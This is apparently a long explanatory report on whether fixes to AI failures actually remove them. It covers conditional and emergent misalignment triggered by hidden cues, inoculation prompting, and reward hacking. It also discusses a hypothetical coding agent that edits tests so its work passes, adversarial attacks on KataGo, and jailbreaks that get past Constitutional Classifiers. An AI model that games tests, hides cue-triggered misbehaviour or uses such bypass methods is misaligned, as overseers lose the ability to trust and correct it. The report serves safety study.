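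In another sycophancy experiment, the researchers told agents to submit only unusual methods. The winning method closed 34% of the headroom on the optimized tests, compared with 23% for the ordinary run at a similar stage, but in the audit it did worse than the ordinary winner and barely better than the unrepaired model. For power seeking, the same instruction left the test score at 41% but made the model far safer in the audit. These were single runs, but they show that a combined score can be a poor predictor of behaviour in conversation.

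Prompt injection provides the best evidence that a repair reached a whole class of failures. After training on several tests, the model improved in an agent setting it hadn't trained for, and its audit score fell by 6.6 points in situations the auditor invented. These results would be unlikely if the model had only learned five narrow habits. They don't show that it would resist a determined attacker, because Petri's auditor had at most five turns and didn't run the kind of adaptive search that defeated earlier defences.

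A developer could investigate the boundary more directly by repeating the repair, leaving out a different test each time. With five tests, this takes five repairs, each built from four tests and checked on the fifth. If every omitted test improves, the five probably share a cause. If one improves only when the repair includes it, it probably belongs to another class. Chen and colleagues' method takes about half an hour of training on a small model, so repeating it would be practical, though much less so on a leading model.

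Leaving tests out can't reveal a failure that none of the tests measures. The researchers acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that even Petri is only a proxy for behaviour in real use. Claude models also proposed the repairs, checked the code, played the user and judged the conversations, so they may share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that shared weights and training data may make AI systems' mistakes more correlated than people's, so individually sound results could still lead to an overconfident overall assessment.

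A commenter in an online discussion of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that held-out data doesn't help if everyone has defined the relevant evidence too narrowly. OpenAI could have held back half the questions in every test it ran on the sycophantic GPT-4o update and still launched it, because none of those tests tracked sycophancy.

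## Checking whether the failure was removed or only hidden

A test for the right failure can still miss it if the model misbehaves only in circumstances the test leaves out. Suppose the postage agent's supplier responds to the test edits by training the agent on thousands of honest, helpful conversations. Afterwards the agent answers every question about cheating well. But it may still edit tests when a request resembles the coding tasks on which it learned to edit them, and those are the requests the firm will send.

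Most of the evidence on this problem comes from studies of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on bad examples in a narrow domain. Researchers can easily produce it, apply a repair and check whether any misbehaviour remains.

### Can good behaviour spread too?

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extends this finding to models trained on bad advice. The OpenAI researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

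To find out why, the researchers split the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that training had strengthened. One of these features responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the badly trained copies. A plausible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that imitating a bad one makes bad car advice easier to produce but also leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models.

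If so much misbehaviour has a common cause, a small repair might remove all of it. The OpenAI researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it further on secure code. They asked it 44 questions that might bring out malicious, illegal or unethical answers. After 35 steps of the further training, with four examples in each, the rate of such answers was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead brought the rate down to 0.5%, even though the original fault was in code.

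On a wider range of questions, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice may therefore have mainly stopped the habit of writing insecure code from spreading, without removing it.

### Poisoned fish recipes

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether repairs like these remove the misbehaviour or confine it to particular contexts. Conditional misalignment is misbehaviour that appears only when the input resembles the bad training data, so standard tests miss it.

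In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. In one version, 20% of the recipes were poisoned. The researchers then wrote eight pairs of questions unrelated to cooking safety, each with an ordinary version and one that mentioned fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. These are the rates of misaligned answers for three of the pairs:

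| Question | Ordinary version | Fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
| Historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% (a seafood dinner) |
| Feeling bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% (a fishing trip) |

The model also scored as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so a developer who used only ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong. The misalignment was less well hidden in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned.

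Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad data changes both a model's general behaviour and its behaviour around particular cues. Safe recipes for other dishes counteract the general change, but they don't train the model to behave differently around fish, because none of them includes it.

### What three repairs left behind

Mixing in good data is a common repair, but it can hide a failure on ordinary questions without removing it. When researchers mixed insecure code with helpful conversations in different proportions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When they asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as Python text, the rates rose to 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1.

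Using much less insecure code made surprisingly little difference to GPT-4o. When only 20% of the mixture was insecure code, the model still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in the code-like format. The misbehaviour also extended beyond code, to questions about things like gender roles and what the model would do as ruler of the world.

Training on good data afterwards did much better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared. In the code-like format the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions. The original GPT-4o's rate in that format was zero, so the training had not fully restored it. In one copy that the researchers examined closely, all of the remaining misbehaviour came from two of the eight questions.

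Inoculation prompting, which gives a model permission to misbehave during training, had less predictable results. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described the model as malicious. The finished models behaved well without a system prompt, but some harmless prompts, including one that asked for honesty, brought the misbehaviour back. The same prompts did not cause misbehaviour in the original GPT-4.1 or in copies trained on secure code.

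In one case, inoculation left a hidden failure that was worse than the original one. The training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, among about 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used that format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt, but nearly always did when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt. The same prompt reduced the rate to zero in the models trained without it. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning could bring the persona back, although the rate varied greatly between training runs. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly reports that, with a different form of inoculation, negating the cue often failed to prevent misbehaviour.

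### Training on a model's own answers

Inoculation often left less behind when the model learned from its own answers, known as on-policy data, than when it learned from another model's. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues asked models to answer trivia questions wrongly, then trained them on those answers with an inoculation prompt. They restored the prompt and measured misaligned answers to unrelated questions:

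| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

The benefit of on-policy data ranged from very large to negligible, so a developer can't assume that it will solve the problem. GPT-4.1 did better in another experiment, where the training requests explained that the insecure code was for teaching. When given a similar explanation at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 8.0% of the time if it had been trained on another model's code, but never if it had been trained on its own.

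Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers that Qwen3-32B had produced after writing out its reasoning. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate was 3.1% when the training data included this reasoning and 6.3% with the answers alone. The reasoning may help because it includes the explanation that the user wants a wrong answer, which gives the model an innocent reason for producing one.

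### How serious the remainder is

These repairs were worth making because they lowered misbehaviour on ordinary questions and usually lowered it even when the cue was present. But the experiments were small and artificial, and the researchers had made the training data bad on purpose. Because they knew what was in it, they could choose cues that resembled it. A developer who doesn't know which examples caused a failure would find the cue much harder to identify, but most users would also be less likely to encounter it.

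For a coding agent, however, cues from coding data are part of every job. Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic case from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose models had learned to hack rewards during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat removed the models' misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in that setting. It may have worked well because reinforcement learning normally uses the model's own attempts and because these models reasoned in writing. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning themselves.

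### Accidental cues in ordinary training

Ordinary training data, not just poisoned data, can tie a behaviour to an irrelevant cue. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain that developers assemble training data from many collections, each with its own purpose and style. A model may learn to associate the behaviour a collection is meant to teach with that collection's style.

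When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it said that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues tried many wordings of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku rejected the sum every time when asked "Is 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The model could do the arithmetic, but whether it rejected a correct sum depended on how the question was worded.

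The researchers traced a similar fault in Tülu 3 to its training data, which the model's developers have published. One collection of about 11,000 examples taught the model to challenge users' mistakes and be less sycophantic. Roughly 250 of them corrected questions that credited someone with an invention that wasn't theirs, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. After this training, Tülu 3 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod when asked a question in the same form. A developer who trains a chatbot to reject wrong sums could similarly end up with one that rejects correct ones.

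The false denials became less common when the researchers trained new models with fewer of these examples or added questions about true inventions, and the models still rejected over 90% of false claims. This suggests that safe fish recipes would help with the fish recipe failure too, because they address the association directly and safe recipes for other dishes don't. Later training was less reliable. In the cases Murray and colleagues followed through Tülu 3's reinforcement learning, it strengthened some unwanted associations and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them.

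Most of these failures are annoying rather than malicious. Murray and colleagues used an automated search designed to find them, so its success rate doesn't show how often users encounter them. The study shows that models pick up accidental cues in ordinary training, which makes it more plausible that conditional misalignment could arise there too. It doesn't show that released models would act maliciously if given the right cue.

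### Training a model to be consistent

If a cue changes a model's behaviour, one possible repair is to train the model to behave the same way with and without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took models they had trained to misbehave and tested seven methods of making them more consistent.

Two of the methods pair a plain prompt with a version that contains a cue, such as the user's own wrong answer. One trains the model to give the same answer to both, and the other makes its internal activations match. These are the average changes in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, over 20 runs for each combination:

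| Failure | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Matching answers reduced sycophancy in 7 of the 20 runs, so the evidence that it makes sycophancy worse is weak. Matching activations reduced it in only two. The sycophantic models often misbehaved on the plain prompts too, so the training gave them bad behaviour to copy. Consistency training can repair a model only if it already behaves well without the cue.

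Deployed chatbots may be less vulnerable to this. In a separate comparison, consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in base models but hardly changed it in models already trained as assistants. But across the study, an average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. Africa and Mani therefore recommend testing for safety after consistency training as well as before.

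### Comparing matched pairs

The fish experiment suggests a practical way to check any repair. A developer writes two versions of each test question that differ only in a feature of the data that caused the failure, then compares the answers. For the postage agent, the check could go like this:

1. List what the original training tasks had in common. They might all have involved prices, a folder with a writable test file and the same system prompt.
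2. Write pairs of tasks that differ in one of these features at a time. For example, one version asks for a function in an ordinary chat, and the other places the same request in a folder like those used in training.
3. Bring the topic, format and system prompt gradually closer to the training tasks. Include prompts that forbid cheating, since opposite instructions have also worked as cues.
4. Run each version many times, on both the repaired agent and a comparable agent that never had the bad training.

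For pair $i$, let $p_i$ be the failure rate on the ordinary version and $q_i$ the rate on the version with the cue. The average gap over $n$ pairs is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i-p_i).$$

The developer then subtracts the comparison agent's gap from the repaired agent's. Without this step, a gap could just mean that the cue makes the task harder. Murray and colleagues made such a comparison when they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in a style from Tülu 3's training data. Tülu 3's accuracy fell by 14%, while the accuracy of another model, Qwen2, barely changed, so the style probably did not make the questions harder in themselves.

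A gap of zero is good news only if both failure rates are low, because an agent that edits tests in every setting also has no gap. The developer should also look at each pair, not just the average.

Detecting a rare failure requires sampling many answers. At the 0.41% rate that remained in GPT-4o, a developer who sampled 100 answers would see no failures about two times in three. They would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Comparing two repairs takes even more. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares ordinary inoculation with a modified version under a harmless cue, and found 5 misaligned answers out of 742 for one and 6 out of 731 for the other. Those counts are too small to show which repair is better.

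The developer may not know which data caused the failure, or may have too many possible cues to test. Internal measurements can help narrow the search. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly revive a suppressed behaviour produce internal activity close to that produced by the inoculation prompt. Similarity of internal activity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity of wording, so a developer could use it to choose which prompts to test first.

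Developers can also use internal features to spot signs of a problem before any test fails. In the OpenAI experiments, the feature linked to morally dubious characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the measured rate of misaligned answers was still zero. A developer who saw this would have good reason to keep looking, but would still need to find the prompts that trigger the misbehaviour.

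## What happens over repeated rounds of failure and repair

A developer who repairs a failure and finds no trace of it afterwards still doesn't know what the next search will find. Suppose the email assistant's developer pays testers to attack each new version and fixes whatever they report. After a year, successful attacks may be rarer, take longer to find, or all rely on one narrow trick. Or the testers may find as many attacks as before, but different ones.

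If attacks only take longer to find, fewer people will look for them, but the class of failure still exists. If each round brings attacks with a new cause, the developer has been repairing several classes one after another. A single repair can't show which of these is happening. One of the best-documented series of repairs comes from the board game Go.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to enclose territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. It is already superhuman at 64 visits per move.

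Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. This rule is exact and applies to every move, so it eliminated the whole class of failure.

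A new adversary trained against the repaired program found an attack that was much harder to fix. In this cyclic attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and the adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late to save the ring. A human amateur would capture the small group first. This adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million, although it loses to amateurs.

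### Four versions of KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adversarial training against the cyclic attack. The developer started some of the games KataGo played against itself, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions containing the dangerous ring, and added more positions as online players found other versions of the attack.

Against the original adversary, this worked. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a site that accompanies the research, reports that the May 2023 version won 94.1% of games against it even without search. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, did the same for two later versions. The training column below gives the computing each adversary needed beyond the one it started from, in days on one graphics processor:

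| KataGo version | Further training of the adversary | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 2,223 days (from scratch) | 97% | Not reported |
| May 2023 | 1,155 days | 47% | Not reported |
| December 2023 | 1,098 days | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 293 days | 75% | 56% |

The developer had added positions from the December attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. Even so, the next adversary won more often at both levels of search and needed less additional training. These results give no evidence that attacks were becoming harder to develop. They also don't prove that KataGo became weaker, because this adversary was a different program trained on a different schedule.

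Because the 56% win rate is lower than the original adversary's win rates against the unrepaired program, Tseng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training complicates attacks and "may narrow the range" of them. This evidence is indirect, since a win rate measures how well one attack works, not how many different attacks would work. To measure the range, researchers would have to train many adversaries from different starting points and count the distinct attacks they find.

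In one such experiment, Tseng and colleagues found a new class of failure by training an early adversary, which had not yet learned the cyclic attack, against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from taking one back. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more. The weakness may have existed before the repairs, but training against the cyclic attack had not removed it.

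### Nine rounds of training

KataGo's developer used few adversarial positions and cared mostly about ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive repair, which approximates robust optimization. They trained KataGo, with 18% of its games against the current adversary, until it reliably beat that adversary. Then they trained the adversary until it usually won again, and repeated this for nine rounds.

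The final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of games against the adversaries it had trained against, but the next adversary in the series won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Like every adversary in the series, it used a cyclic attack. The rings and the stones inside them varied in ways that make little difference to a person, but KataGo's defence didn't reliably carry over from one variation to the next.

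The researchers also trained an adversary that had not taken part in any of the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, again with a cyclic attack, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The repair had made KataGo much harder for such an attacker to beat, if KataGo searched enough.

The repair also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The original version beat the repaired one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Tests against adversaries alone wouldn't reveal this decline, just as they wouldn't reveal over-refusal in a chatbot.

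### Changing the network

Training on rings might fail because the network can't represent them well. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network learned a local method of judging groups that breaks down on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

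The transformer-based Go program reached roughly the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits, but an adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits with a cyclic attack. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, although it is so weak at ordinary Go that it should almost never win.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. Tseng and colleagues describe the network as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable to cyclic positions.

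If the network design isn't the cause, self-play is the most likely remaining candidate. A program that always faces an opponent with its own habits may rarely see a ring that both players misjudge, and when it does, neither player punishes the mistake. The developer's positions add examples of the failure but leave most of this training unchanged. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against more varied opponents, which would address the suspected cause more directly. They tested no version later than May 2024, so their results don't show whether KataGo's later training did any better.

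### How Go differs from language models

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy case. The adversary can only make legal moves, whereas an attacker can send a language model almost any text. KataGo is far better than people at its task, and anyone can tell who won. They conclude that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in more open-ended uses.

Other differences favour the developers of language models. In the Go experiments, the adversary could practise against a frozen program for as long as its training budget allowed. A company that runs its own chatbot can watch for attacks, close accounts and change its defences while the attacker is still working. A chatbot can also decline to answer, whereas a Go program has to make a move. And a jailbreak may produce an answer too vague or inaccurate to be useful, while a loss at Go is always complete.

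KataGo's history is therefore good evidence that a class of failure can survive many sensible repairs, but it is weak evidence about how much similar repairs would slow someone attacking a chatbot.

### The time it takes to find a jailbreak

For deployed language models, the best public measure of progress over time is how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known attack. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

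This is much clearer progress than KataGo's. But the Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The Institute also doesn't name the two systems, so the comparison may not show one company's successive repairs.

The improvement was also narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the Institute, Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time for the same kind of request ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Someone who looked only at the best-defended subject in the best-defended model would greatly overestimate how far the repairs had spread.

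Davies attributes the gains to companies' targeted investment in filters and training. The gains did not come mainly from models becoming more capable. In a public contest, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attacks. Davies calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" and says attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. The measured times may therefore understate the improvement in defenses, because an attack that experts find in seven hours with better tools might have taken them much longer a year earlier.

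### Successive versions of a filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter both a model's inputs and its outputs, are one of the investments behind these gains. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then has a language model generate training examples from it, including disguised versions.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a model guarded by prototype filters. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though the guarded model also refused many harmless requests. With a more practical version of the filters, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14% without filters. This version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage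 points and computing costs by 23.7%. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, later found one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

Anthropic's researchers then looked for further weaknesses and found two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the filters. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a filter that reads each answer together with the request, and then made it cheaper in two further versions. Paid testers attacked all four systems. The table counts high-risk jailbreaks, which answered at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

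| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts per jailbreak | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 100 |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 150 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 28 |
| A check of the model's activations, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 |

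The final system refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, so its result is unlikely to come from being more cautious in general. It is also much cheaper to run than the first system, which makes it easier for a company to use on all its traffic.

Testers found too few jailbreaks to rank the last three systems. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the second, and each attempt had an independent chance of success, testers would still have found at most one jailbreak in it about 48% of the time. Combining these three systems allows a stronger comparison with the first, since they had 8 jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. Even this comparison is approximate, because the filters protected different models and the researchers changed the questions and payments partway through.

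Time to discovery is less consistent. Four jailbreaks got the first system to answer all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only jailbreak that did this to the second system took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the third or fourth. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who relied on the bounty alone might have concluded that the third system had none.

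The attacks that remain may also be less useful. When the researchers applied two attacks of the newly discovered kinds to Claude Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. So a repair can reduce the harm from a class of failure by forcing attackers to use methods that make the model's answers worse. The gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that degrade the answers less.

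### Higher costs and the end of a class

None of these results shows that a class of failure has ended. If one had, attackers would keep failing even as they spent more and changed their methods. KataGo's early passing meets this standard because an exact rule prevents it. The cyclic attack and universal jailbreaks don't meet it. In the case of the cyclic attack, new adversaries found it again after every repair.

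Making attacks harder is still worthwhile, but the difficulty can fall suddenly. The UK AI Security Institute also reports a fully automated attack that it believes is the first to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. More than 3,700 hours of human testing had produced only one complete success against them. Once someone has built such a tool, the time a person would need no longer measures how hard an attack is.

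An attack is also much cheaper to reuse than to discover. Human experts can copy the cyclic attack by hand, and the weaker model in the Institute's comparison took 10 minutes because somebody had already published an attack that worked. If finding an attack takes $F$ hours and people use it $n$ times before the developer blocks it, the cost of discovery per use is

$$\frac{F}{n}.$$

An attacker who spends seven hours finding an attack has spent about four minutes per use if it works 100 times, compared with seven hours if it works only once. A developer can therefore increase the attacker's time per use by making attacks harder to find, which increases $F$, or by blocking them sooner, which reduces $n$.

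### Rapid response

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed using one observed jailbreak to try to block similar ones before attackers find them. When a developer notices a new jailbreak, a language model writes many variants aimed at other harmful requests. The developer then retrains an input filter on these variants, along with ordinary requests that the filter should let through.

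The researchers tested this with six known jailbreak strategies and three models. They gave the filter one successful example of each strategy and generated up to 1,000 variants from it. The average attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions of the strategies that the filter had not seen. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

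Much of this came from the generated variants. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the filter learned only from the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it learned from the full set of variants. Another type of repair, blocking particular patterns of text, also worked well on the same strategies after one example, but lost more of its effect on the altered versions. Like the rule against editing the postage tests, it was tied more closely to the form of the failure.

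Still, the altered versions were related to attacks the filter had learned from. They were also static, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks show how much that can matter. The results are good evidence that a fast repair works against closely related attacks, but they don't show that it would stop a new strategy. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the system works might design attacks to get around it.

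Later experience fits this fairly well. The UK AI Security Institute partly credits recent progress to companies' efforts to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks, alongside safety training and better monitoring, but doesn't measure how much each contributed. Anthropic also trained its first classifiers on generated variations of known jailbreaks, but still had to replace their design when researchers found attacks that exploited how the two filters were arranged. Training on more variants of the old attacks might not have helped, because neither filter had access to the whole exchange.

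Rapid response also depends on noticing the attack in time. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it. Detecting harm afterwards is acceptable if an attacker needs many conversations to do serious damage, because the developer can step in partway. It is much less useful when one answer is enough, or when an email assistant has already forwarded private correspondence. A developer that has released a model's weights publicly also can't repair the copies other people are running.

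## Judging whether many repairs together are enough

A developer has to decide whether a system is safe enough to release even though nobody has found all of its failures. Suppose the developer of the chatbot that agreed that 18 − 12 is 5 spends a year repairing it, then runs 3,000 test conversations without seeing a failure. The developer still needs to know how often users could run into failures, how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered, and how much the filters around the model will catch.

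### What a clean test shows

If each conversation fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ conversations in a row are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 3,000 clean conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If users then have 1.2 billion conversations with the chatbot, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1.2 million failures. The true number may be far lower, but this test can't show that. To bring the bound down to 1,200 failures, the developer would need three million clean conversations. Each repair also changes the model, so the count of clean conversations should start again after the latest repair.

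The calculation assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the ones users will have. The test puts no limit on how often conversations longer than those it includes will fail. If 2% of real conversations were that long and all of them failed, the overall failure rate could be as high as 2.1%, or about 25 million failures. Running more short conversations would hardly lower that figure. Short tests can easily miss such failures. GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed no stereotypes in the first five turns of Tang and colleagues' conversations but did so in a fifth of them by turn 25.

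The bound is even less useful against an adaptive attacker, who doesn't choose messages at random. If one message in a million gets past the model's training, the average failure rate is very low, but an attacker who finds that message can send it every time.

### Estimating rare failures

Millions of tests are expensive, especially when a person or another model has to judge each answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheaper way to estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. Chat models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same request might produce thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer.

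To show how much this matters, the researchers put 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five fairly small open models. They first took a single answer to each request, with the model always choosing the likeliest next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each. These are the shares of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
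| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second. The second column is also sensitive to mistakes by the automatic judge that scored the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 50,000, those errors alone could account for Olmo's 17.9%.

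Angell and colleagues' cheaper method is importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by steering its activations towards harmful answers, sample from the copy, and correct for the difference. For $k$ sampled answers $x_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model gives that answer, $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the copy does, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it once in ten. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer should appear about 50 times. Each appearance counts as only a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05 failures in 500, or one in 10,000.

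The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for estimating rates of sycophancy and hallucination on small sets of leading questions, and it saved more samples on sycophancy because sycophantic answers were rarer. A developer could use it to check whether a repair had reduced a failure from one in 1,000 answers to one in 100,000. An ordinary test of 100 answers would probably find no failures at either rate.

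An estimate for one wording of a request can still be a poor guide to another wording. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguard. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

To predict the worst case among requests they hadn't tested, Angell and colleagues estimated the share of requests whose risk is at most some threshold $\tau$. If that share is $F(\tau)$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds the threshold is

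$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

They estimated $F$ from 30% of the rewordings and accurately predicted the risk in the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request probably had versions in both groups. The result therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests more than about new kinds of request. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason in writing before answering.

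*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a behaviour occurs across many prompts, using only the model's replies. Its method, RareTrap, generates prompts at random by a fixed procedure, keeps those that produce the most extreme replies, searches near those prompts for ones that produce worse replies, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth and a fifth of the final sample counts as severe, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or one in 5,000.

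Eshra and colleagues tried this on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for replies that were far too long and, in the ten open-weight models, for endless repetition. The estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently, so they use the probabilities to compare models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use. A failure rate such as one in a million is incomplete without a description of the requests it applies to.

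### Estimating how many kinds remain

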